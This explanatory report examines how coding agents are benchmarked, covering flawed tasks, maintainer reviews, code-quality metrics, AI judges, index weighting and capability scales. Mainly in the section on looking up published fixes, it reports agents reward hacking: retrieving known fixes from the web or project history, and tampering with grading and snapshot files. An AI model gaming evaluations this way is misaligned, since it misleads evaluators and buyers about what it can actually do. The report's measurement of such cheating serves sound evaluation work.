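In June, the best model on the old version failed one task in five. On the repaired version, Opus 5 fails four of the 642 tasks. The newer models are stronger, but much of the old failure rate must have come from flaws in the tasks. The repairs also made the work easier, because the instructions now mention details that an agent previously had to guess. This brings the scores closer together, as fuller instructions did in the earlier 20-task example. Opus 5 still leads GPT-6 Astra by 16 tasks, which is more than chance would produce, though the two ran in different harnesses at different effort levels. Kimi K3 leads GPT-6 Astra by only four tasks and trails it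 by one on the hard subset.

A test that rejects correct code may not hurt all models equally. A model can still pass if it has memorised the original fix or happens to choose the same names as the original developer. Grading faults can also penalise a model for how it works. Some projects store the expected output of their tests in snapshot files. In 44 runs, an agent had edited snapshot files that the grader also needed to replace, so the old grader couldn't apply its tests. A model that edits these files would lose more points this way than one that leaves them alone, even if both fix the bug.

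These audits take so much work that few benchmarks have had one. Epoch AI had estimated the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%, well below what OpenAI found when it looked more closely. In October 2026, Epoch AI started a series of benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch AI didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on four other benchmarks.

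### Looking up the published fix

Of these problems, reward hacking varies most from model to model. Liu and Han first ran their agents with web access, then took them offline. With web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

The attempts that fetched a fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that never used the network. The two groups may have faced tasks of different difficulty, so lookups may not explain the whole 25-point gap. But if the attempts that didn't fetch a fix passed 71% of the time, the overall pass rate would be about 89%. No DeepSeek or Qwen model exceeded 84% offline, even on the easier tasks. With web access, the cheaper models would have appeared much closer to Claude than they are. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from the runs with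 web access.

Claude models do sometimes look up the answers to benchmark tasks. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports on tests at Cursor, which makes a code editor and a competing model called Composer. In 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. VentureBeat reported in May that Datacurve had also caught Claude reading stored answers on that benchmark.

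How often a model cheats seems to depend on its version and on the set-up. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Opus 5, it downloaded the task's own project in only 25 of 642 attempts. Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. A cheating rate measured in one set-up may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

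Jain's team also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, with the published fixes within reach and again with them blocked. Here are the six models at the highest effort level listed for each:

| Model | Fixes within reach | Fixes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% (1st) | 82.0% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% (2nd) | 80.5% (2nd) |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.1% (3rd) | 71.6% (6th) |
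| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% (4th) | 75.2% (4th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% (5th) | 74.4% (5th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% (6th) | 76.1% (3rd) |

Without open network access, Opus 4.8 stays first, but its lead over Opus 4.7 falls from 6.4 points to 1.6, and its lead over GPT-5.4 falls from 12.2 to 6.8. Cursor's own model drops from third to last. Opus 4.6 rises from last to third because it hardly gained from the open network. Only about two points separate third from fifth, so the order of those places may be due to chance.

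Blocking access to the fixes can also widen the gap between models. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 19. Some of these losses may not come from blocking the fixes, because the stricter set-up also cut agents off from documentation and other ordinary help on the web.

Not every published score is inflated this way. Anthropic's June figure for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro was 69.2%, lower than Cursor's result with the fixes blocked. The settings may have differed, but Anthropic's figure shows no sign that lookups raised it.

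### Blocking the answer or scoring it zero

A tester can block lookups or allow them and cancel the passes that used them, and the two methods give very different scores. If Cursor had cancelled the passes in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix, the model would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access instead, the model scored 73%. Opus 4.8 could have worked out most of the fixes it looked up. Dan and colleagues saw the same with another frontier model, which copied the published solution on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them without access to GitHub.

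Cancelled passes therefore reflect a model's conduct more than its skill. A buyer may want to know about conduct, but a ranking with cancelled passes can place a strong model that cheats below a weaker one that doesn't. Blocking web access gives a better estimate of skill but makes the task less realistic, since developers normally have the web.

Artificial Analysis does not count passes obtained by cheating. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, an AI judge reads the full record of every attempt that passes the automatic checks, along with the task, the tests and the reference solution. The attempt scores zero if the agent tampered with the grading or got the answer from somewhere else. Agents may install software and read documentation. They may also search for the answer, as long as they find nothing and then do the work. On FrontierCode 2.0, fixed rules catch clear violations, and a judge reviews doubtful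 ones.

Artificial Analysis charts each agent's reward hacking rate on FrontierCode 2.0, which is the share of all attempts that would have passed but scored zero for a violation. An agent with a rate of 3% therefore lost at most three points to the rule that scores violations as zero. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by four points with the rule applied, so the rule can have put Opus 5.5 ahead only if Astra's rate is at least about four points higher than Opus 5.5's.

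This relies heavily on the judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared AI judges with human reviewers on programming problems that were easy to cheat on. The judges were very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and extra hidden tests added little. The cases that reach the judge on FrontierCode 2.0 are the doubtful ones, which are harder. Both of Artificial Analysis's judges are Claude models, and they review the work of Claude agents and their competitors. If they were more lenient towards one company's agents, the check would distort the ranking.

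The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The firm only began cancelling passes obtained this way on its coding index in August 2026, so a lead on the index from May, June or July may rest partly on answers that an agent looked up.

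## Does code that passes the tests meet an engineer's standard?

A project's maintainers may not want a patch that passes the tests, even when the tests are sound and the agent hasn't cheated. GPT-4 Turbo's repair of Requests, for example, duplicated a function that the library already had. Reviewers look for such duplication. They also check that a change touches only the code it needs to, includes a test that would catch the bug if it returned, and doesn't leave the same bug in a neighbouring function. Hidden tests rarely cover any of this, so a ranking by pass rate could differ from engineers' own ranking.

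### What maintainers did with passing patches

METR (2026) paid four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

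The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore scores each model relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference is 35 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

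The 68% is uncertain by about seven points either way because it is based on 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But a different baseline would raise or lower all the models' scores in the same proportion, so it couldn't change their order. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

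METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the problems.

The order of the models changed too. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time, once by the tests and once by the maintainers' decisions:

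| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. The estimates are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but the maintainers' reasons for rejection also support the drop. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. All five models are now more than a year old, so these results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

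### How FrontierCode turns a review into a score

Having a person review every patch is too slow for a leaderboard that runs each model five times at several effort levels. For FrontierCode, Cognition has maintainers write their standards down in advance. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description of the job and the project's rules on testing and style. Several kinds of check then run on its patch:

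- Ordinary tests check the behaviour, and commands confirm that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules.
- The agent's own tests run on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. A test that passes there wouldn't have caught the bug.
- A scope check compares the files and lines changed with limits that the maintainer set.
- A language model reads the patch and grades its style or design against written instructions.
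- Where many solutions are valid, a language model first adapts the reference tests to the function names and wording that the agent chose.

The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and marks it as blocking or non-blocking. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the non-blocking criteria.

In an invented example, a shop's program exports orders to a spreadsheet, and a comma in a customer's name pushes the later columns out of place. A user reports this for orders, but refund exports have the same fault. The maintainer writes four blocking criteria, worth 70 points together: orders export correctly, refunds export correctly, nothing else breaks, and the agent's new test fails on the old code. Three non-blocking criteria, worth 10 points each, cover using the project's existing helper function, following the project's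 naming style, and writing clear comments.

Patch A repairs both exports and includes a proper test, but it adds its own helper function and ignores the naming style. Patch B is tidy throughout but repairs only the orders export.

| Scoring rule | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the reported bug only | Pass | Pass |
| Points for each criterion met | 80 | 82.5 |
| FrontierCode's rule | 80 | 0 |

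Patch B would score slightly higher if each criterion only added points. Under FrontierCode's rule it scores zero, because it leaves the shop's refund export broken. Cognition calls criteria like the one on refunds "thoroughness" criteria, and emphasized them more in version 2.0.

The rule also means that a model's pass rate can be higher than its score. If every passing patch earns at least 70%, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% could come from a pass rate between 45.5% and 65%, and GPT-6 Astra's 42.8% from one between 42.8% and 61%. Astra may well produce acceptable patches more often than Opus 5.5 but lose more points on style. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, so its pass rate can't be above about 25%, and it is behind the other two on both score and pass rate.

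How strict the blocking criteria should be is a matter of opinion. In one task, the agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a multi-line warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but Cognition counts this as a blocking failure because, if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING writes, only the first line would go to the new destination. That objection is reasonable, but another maintainer might accept the code, given that METR's reviewers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

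Cognition tries to catch unfair criteria before they affect scores. Each task writer has to try to write a lazy solution that passes the checks, and then a valid but unusual one that the checks should accept. In 80% of the 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the original changes had missed. The standard may therefore be higher than the one maintainers usually apply.

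Cognition also has an interest in the result, since it sells a coding agent, Devin, and ranks its own model, SWE-2. Epoch AI, which has no model in the ranking, labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

### Code that an agent has to live with

Maintainers object to badly structured code mainly because it makes the next change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents build on their own work. Its 36 problems are split into 196 stages called checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searching by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote every function to handle only Python has a lot to rewrite. At each checkpoint, the agent sees the new specification and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

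Static measurements track the state of the code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function f gets a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

where CC, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. If one function has 25 lines and a CC of 12, its mass is 60. Four small functions with nine lines and a CC of 4 have a mass of 12 each, so the program's erosion is 60/108, or 0.56. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

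Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, each in its maker's harness, and the table shows seven of them. "All tests" includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, "new tests" excludes them, and "core tests" covers only behaviour that the specification states explicitly.

| Model | All tests | New tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
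| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 9.7% | 13.8% | 40.3% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

No model completed a whole problem without failing a test. On the core tests, GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models score nearly the same, and the open-weight models are well behind. On the full set of tests, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 13 checkpoints, and Kimi K2.6 is ahead of both Claude models. The gaps on the full set are less reliable than they look, because one early mistake can cause a model to fail every later checkpoint of the same problem.

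Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts. In one, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical blocks of code for each of seven options. Models with similar scores can also have different faults. Orlanski compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3 Codex and found that complexity was almost equally concentrated in their code by the end of their attempts, but Opus had 174 duplicated lines per thousand and Codex had 116.

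A set of 473 human-run Python projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, about half the agents' averages. When Orlanski and colleagues prompted GPT-5.5 with a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, just above the human average. The drop in erosion is as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. They tried the prompt only on GPT models, so Opus might have improved as much.

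However, the cleaner code wasn't easier to extend. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5's pass rate on all tests dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion caused later checkpoints to fail, halving it should have helped. The prompt may have done harm in another way, such as by discouraging checks for unusual input, and three to eight checkpoints may be too few for the benefits of good structure to appear. Until someone shows that low erosion leads to fewer failures or less work later, the erosion score measures the code's appearance rather than its maintainability.

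Pass rates are hardly higher for newer models. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passes all tests at 16.3% of checkpoints and GPT-5.6 Sol at 14.3%, a difference of four checkpoints. But Sol is ahead by one checkpoint on the new tests and by three on the core tests. Astra beat Sol by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but whatever produced that lead doesn't seem to help much when an agent has to keep extending its own program.

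### Lower scores or a different order?

Senior SWE-Bench allows the most direct answer, because it scores the same patches with and without quality. As described earlier, Claude Opus 5 had a clear lead on the basic solve rate and only tied for first on the "tasteful" one. Further down, some models change places. The last column divides the tasteful rate by the basic rate, which gives the share of working patches that also met the quality standard. The Opus figures come from Ehrenberg and the others from Snorkel AI:

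| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Working patches that met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 44% | 30.5% | about 69% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 35.8% | 17.9% | 50% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 4.8 produce working code about equally often, but Opus 4.8 produces twice as many patches that meet the standard. With 95 tasks, a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. The reversal among the bottom three is weaker evidence, because GLM-5.2 trails Gemini by only eight tasks on one measure and leads it by only three on the other.

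Quality grading lowers every score, some much more than others, but it hasn't brought a weak model to the top. On the 100 hardest tasks of the first FrontierCode, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 16%, less than half of Opus 4.8's 34.3%, according to Cognition.

The studies disagree about which company's models write better code. Maintainers in METR's study preferred code from Anthropic's models to GPT-5's, but on SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have far lower erosion and verbosity than the Claude models. OpenAI may have improved its models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, or the two methods may measure different things. For example, a maintainer can dislike a short, simple function because it ignores the project's conventions, which neither erosion nor verbosity measures.

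### Language models as reviewers

Both FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench use language models for part of the grading. On Senior SWE-Bench, a "taste judge" compares each patch with the codebase and an expert's solution. According to Snorkel AI, it scores minimality, approach, hygiene, fluency and craftsmanship. On FrontierCode, a good patch loses a few points if the grader wrongly fails it on a non-blocking criterion, but at least 70 if the criterion is blocking.

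Ehrenberg reports that Senior SWE-Bench's judges were in line with expert human annotators, but gives no figure for how often they agreed. A raw percentage wouldn't settle much anyway. If human reviewers reject 80% of patches, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

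A judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of zero. Disagreement among maintainers limits how well any judge can do. If maintainers differ as much as METR's 68% figure suggests, a judge that copied one maintainer perfectly would still often contradict another.

Some developers check their judges against tests instead. Faros AI, which evaluates coding agents on companies' past work, had a language model score several hundred patches for about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with the name of the model that wrote each patch hidden. Faros treated a high score for a patch that had failed the tests as a possible sign of leniency. But some of that benchmark's tests reject correct code, so some of those high scores may have been deserved. Agreement with the tests is also no evidence that a judge can assess qualities the tests don't cover.

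A judge may also overrate code from its own model family. Partly for this reason, Senior SWE-Bench has averaged the scores of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, since July. Ehrenberg found that the pair gave more consistent verdicts on the same patch than a single judge, and scores about 4% lower. He doesn't report whether either judge overrates code from its own family.

Averaging would only partly remove such a bias. If each judge gave its own company's models four extra points, using the Claude judge alone would give Claude models a four-point advantage over all other models. Averaging the Claude and GPT judges' scores would give Claude and GPT models two extra points each. The comparison between those two groups would be fair, but Gemini and Kimi models would be at a two-point disadvantage. If only one judge were biased, its company's models would still gain two points on all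 others.

Comparing the judges with each other can't fully establish whether a Claude judge is biased toward Claude's code, because its high ratings may be accurate. A tester would need human reviewers to rate the patches without knowing which model wrote each one, then check whether the Claude judge overrates Claude's patches more than GPT's. Even a slight bias could decide first place among the three models that tied in July, since a single borderline patch would break the tie.

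## Can one number rank the models, or do they have different strengths?

The rankings so far partly disagree, and someone choosing a model may want a single figure that combines them. Artificial Analysis averages a few benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that puts many language models and benchmarks on one scale. METR converts an agent's results into the length of task it can handle. Each figure treats software engineering skill as a single quantity. If models have different strengths, their order depends on the method used to calculate the figure.

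### An average and its weights

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis is a plain average of three scores. Since November 2026 these have been FrontierCode 2.0 (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 tasks) and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 questions about how a codebase works. Each agent attempts every task three times.

A third of the index comes from SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which an agent traces code and explains what it does. The agent fails a task if it changes any of the project's tracked files. A judge model checks each answer against about ten written criteria, votes five times on each criterion, and passes the answer only if it meets all of them. Skill at explaining code may matter little to a buyer who wants an agent to write it.

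The three benchmarks have equal weight in the index, but Terminal-Bench has fewer tasks, so each of its tasks counts for more. One Terminal-Bench task is worth half a point on the index, while a task from either of the other benchmarks is worth about a quarter of a point.

Equal weights don't give the benchmarks equal influence on the ranking either, because a benchmark on which all models score alike doesn't affect their order. The scores of the eight models compared earlier spanned 6.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 45.7 points on version 4.0. At a weight of one third, version 2.1 could separate the models by only about two points on an index, while version 4.0 could separate them by about 15.

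An invented example shows how weights can decide which model ranks higher. Model P scores 50% on code changes, 54% on terminal tasks and 46% on questions. Model Q scores 40%, 62% and 54%.

| Weighting | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each benchmark | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Equal weight for each of the 322 tasks | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| Half for code changes, a quarter for each of the others | 50.0 | 49.0 |

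Q leads by two points under the index's rule, and P leads by one if code changes count for half. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, P's lead is

w₁(P₁ − Q₁) + w₂(P₂ − Q₂) + w₃(P₃ − Q₃)

A model that beats another on all three benchmarks stays ahead whatever the weights. If each model leads on at least one, some weights will reverse their order, though nobody may want to use those weights. In September, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 62 to 55 on the index, although it trailed by four points on DeepSWE, which was then one of the three benchmarks. Astra led by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the totals imply a lead of about six on the codebase questions. Sol would move ahead only if DeepSWE had about three quarters of the total weight, so Astra's lead would survive most changes that critics of the weights might propose. Astra is tied with Claude Fable 5.1, however, and a slight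 change in the weights could put either model ahead.

Averaging does reduce chance variation. If two models disagree on tasks as often as assumed earlier for FrontierCode, the gap between them on the index has a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 3.6 to 5.1 on the individual benchmarks. A lead of two or three points on the index could still be due to chance.

### Eight versions between May and November

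Artificial Analysis has changed the index seven times since launching it:

| Version | From (2026) | Code changes | Terminal tasks | Codebase questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | SWE-bench Pro, hard subset | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Partial credit |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE | Same | Same |
| 1.2 | July | Same | Same | All criteria must pass |
| 1.3 | July | Same | Same | Pass rule refined |
| 1.4 | August | Same | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same |
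| 1.5 | September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 | Same | GPT-6 Luna as judge, 127 criteria reworded |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Same |

The September change to the index lowered both models' scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 70 and GPT-6 Astra 67 on 3 September, but both had 62 on 9 September, with Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the index. A chart joining the two dates would wrongly suggest that both models had got worse at programming. The tie is only weak evidence that the harder tasks suit Astra better, because Fable 5.1's original three-point lead was little more than one standard error.

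Changing the scoring rule can matter as much as changing the tasks. Suppose one model meets 95% of the criteria for the codebase questions and another meets 97%, and meeting one criterion doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. With partial credit, their scores differ by two points. Under the July rule, which requires a model to meet every criterion, they pass about 58% and 73% of the questions if each has ten or eleven criteria.

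If one model scores 62 in September and another scores 62 in November, we therefore learn little about whether the later model is better. The index can be used to compare agents scored under the same version, but measuring progress over time requires running old and new models on the same tasks.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

An average also breaks down when models have taken different tests. A model that took only hard ones would look weak beside a model that took only easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

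expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Ge and colleagues use, C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b determines how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 80% on Easy, which puts it about 14 points above Easy's difficulty, and 50% on Hard, which puts it at Hard's difficulty. Hard is therefore about 14 points more difficult than Easy. Model Y was tested only on Hard and scored 73%, which puts it ten points above X, so the formula predicts that it would score about 92% on Easy. Epoch AI makes inferences like these for all models and benchmarks at once, using only the scores. It includes a model only if at least four of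 its scores are between 10% and 90%.

Scores rise with ECI much faster on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, where models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, it needs about 35. The same ECI gap can therefore correspond to different score gaps in percentage points.

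The scale's zero is arbitrary too, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two highest-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

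In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the formula. Barry (2026) gives two reasons in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of one best value. The published ECI is the average of that range, and its middle 90% is called a "credible interval". Epoch AI can also calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Stewart reports a probability of 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1.

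These percentages are easier to use than two overlapping intervals, but they hold only if the formula is right, including its assumption that each model has one capability. They also depend on technical choices. For example, Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9% because the curve never reaches 100%. Tim H (2026) objects to the effect of that choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. It could matter because, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% corresponds to a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to one 69 points above. A difference of 0.9 percentage points in score can therefore correspond to a larger capability gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, though a model's other scores limit how much one result can change its ECI.

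### What 164 and 167 mean

Epoch AI also publishes a software version, the SWE-ECI. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and finds the capability that best fits a model's scores on software engineering benchmarks alone. A model whose SWE-ECI is higher than its general ECI does better on software than its results elsewhere would predict.

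Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures, which predate the Bayesian revision's published scores:

| Model | General ECI | SWE-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads by two points in general and trails by three on software. Its score on mathematics, 170, was a record.

On a benchmark of matching difficulty, a three-point lead comes to about 16 percentage points if the slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, and about six if it is as shallow as WeirdML's. On a much easier benchmark, the lead can disappear. For example, models at 164 and 167 would both score about 98 or 99% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI found that the best general ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so three points is about two and a half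 months of progress.

Chance could account for some of the three-point gap between the software scores of Astra and Fable 5.1. The older method gave OpenAI's o3 a general ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the two software scores had intervals of that width and independent errors, the gap would be about two standard errors. If the intervals were twice as wide, it would be about one. Software scores are likely to have wider intervals than general scores because they use fewer benchmarks.

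A model needs scores on only two software benchmarks to get a SWE-ECI. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the model's scores at random, allowing repeats, and refits the capability each time. With two scores, half of the draws contain both and the rest contain the same score twice. If the two benchmarks happen to imply similar capabilities, the interval could be narrow even though a third might have implied a different one.

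The SWE-ECI can't separate the model from its harness either. Epoch AI combines its own runs with outside leaderboards and developers' reports, and the developers may have chosen flattering results. The independent runs reduce that bias but don't remove it.

These figures are not directly comparable with later ones, because all the results are fitted together and new results can change a model's score even when its own results haven't changed. Astra's general ECI was 166 in Lee's comparison and 169 in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174. The Bayesian revision moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The ten-point gap between Fable 5.2's 174 and Astra's SWE-ECI of 164 compares a general score with a software score from a different month.

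### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where nobody has done the task. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length matters equally, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight.

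A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would pass about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would pass 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes. A model with the same horizon and a slope of 1.2 would pass 80% of tasks that take 54 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same horizon even though one is much more reliable on short tasks.

The formula resembles Epoch AI's, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on human working time, while Epoch AI infers it from how well other models do. A job that takes people a long time but is easy for models therefore counts as hard for METR and easy for Epoch AI. When the ECI launched, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, and applied to software scores, Fable 5.1's three-point lead would correspond to a time horizon about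 50% longer.

METR's 2025 estimates for two rival models show how uncertain time horizons can be. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (95% interval from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours) and Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). The second estimate is about twice the first, but the intervals overlap. Because both models attempted largely the same tasks, a paired comparison would measure the difference between them more precisely than the two separate intervals suggest.

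METR didn't think Opus 4.5 could handle 20-hour tasks, and attributed the high upper limit to a shortage of long tasks in its collection. For example, suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model passes 70% of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but no task is long enough to show where success drops to half, so the estimate depends on the slope. A slope of 0.9 gives about 31 hours, 0.6 gives 43 and 0.4 gives 70. Results on the shorter tasks determine the slope, so small differences there could put the estimated horizons of two leading models in this position 20 hours apart.

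Longer tasks are expensive to build, and it is hard to estimate how long they take people. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the human time needed to rebuild gotree is about eight times its lowest, while the time horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 differ by about a factor of two.

A model's horizon also depends on the tasks and on how success is judged. GPT-5's horizon was over two hours on METR's own tasks. In the maintainer study, it was under one hour when tests determined success, and only minutes when maintainers did.

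### Better at software than the general score predicts

Astra's two figures in Lee's comparison are some evidence against a single underlying capability. Epoch AI is almost certain that Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 in general, but Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. If every benchmark measured the same thing, Astra should have been ahead on software too, apart from chance.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern across most generations of Claude models in May, so it is less likely to be a fluke of one pair of models. Their software scores were higher than their general scores, and their mathematics scores were lower. The software advantage persisted in the newest models, but the mathematics gap may have been closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.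 By Lee's figures, Fable 5.1's software score is three points above its general score, and Astra's is two points below.

Luck in a single evaluation is less likely to explain a repeated pattern, but the pattern has more than one possible cause. We can't distinguish between these causes using the SWE-ECI. Anthropic may have trained its models more heavily on programming. It may also have prepared them for the kinds of tasks in coding benchmarks, which would raise their SWE-ECI more than their usefulness on other code. Repeatedly evaluating the models with a harness that suits them, such as Claude Code, could also produce the pattern.

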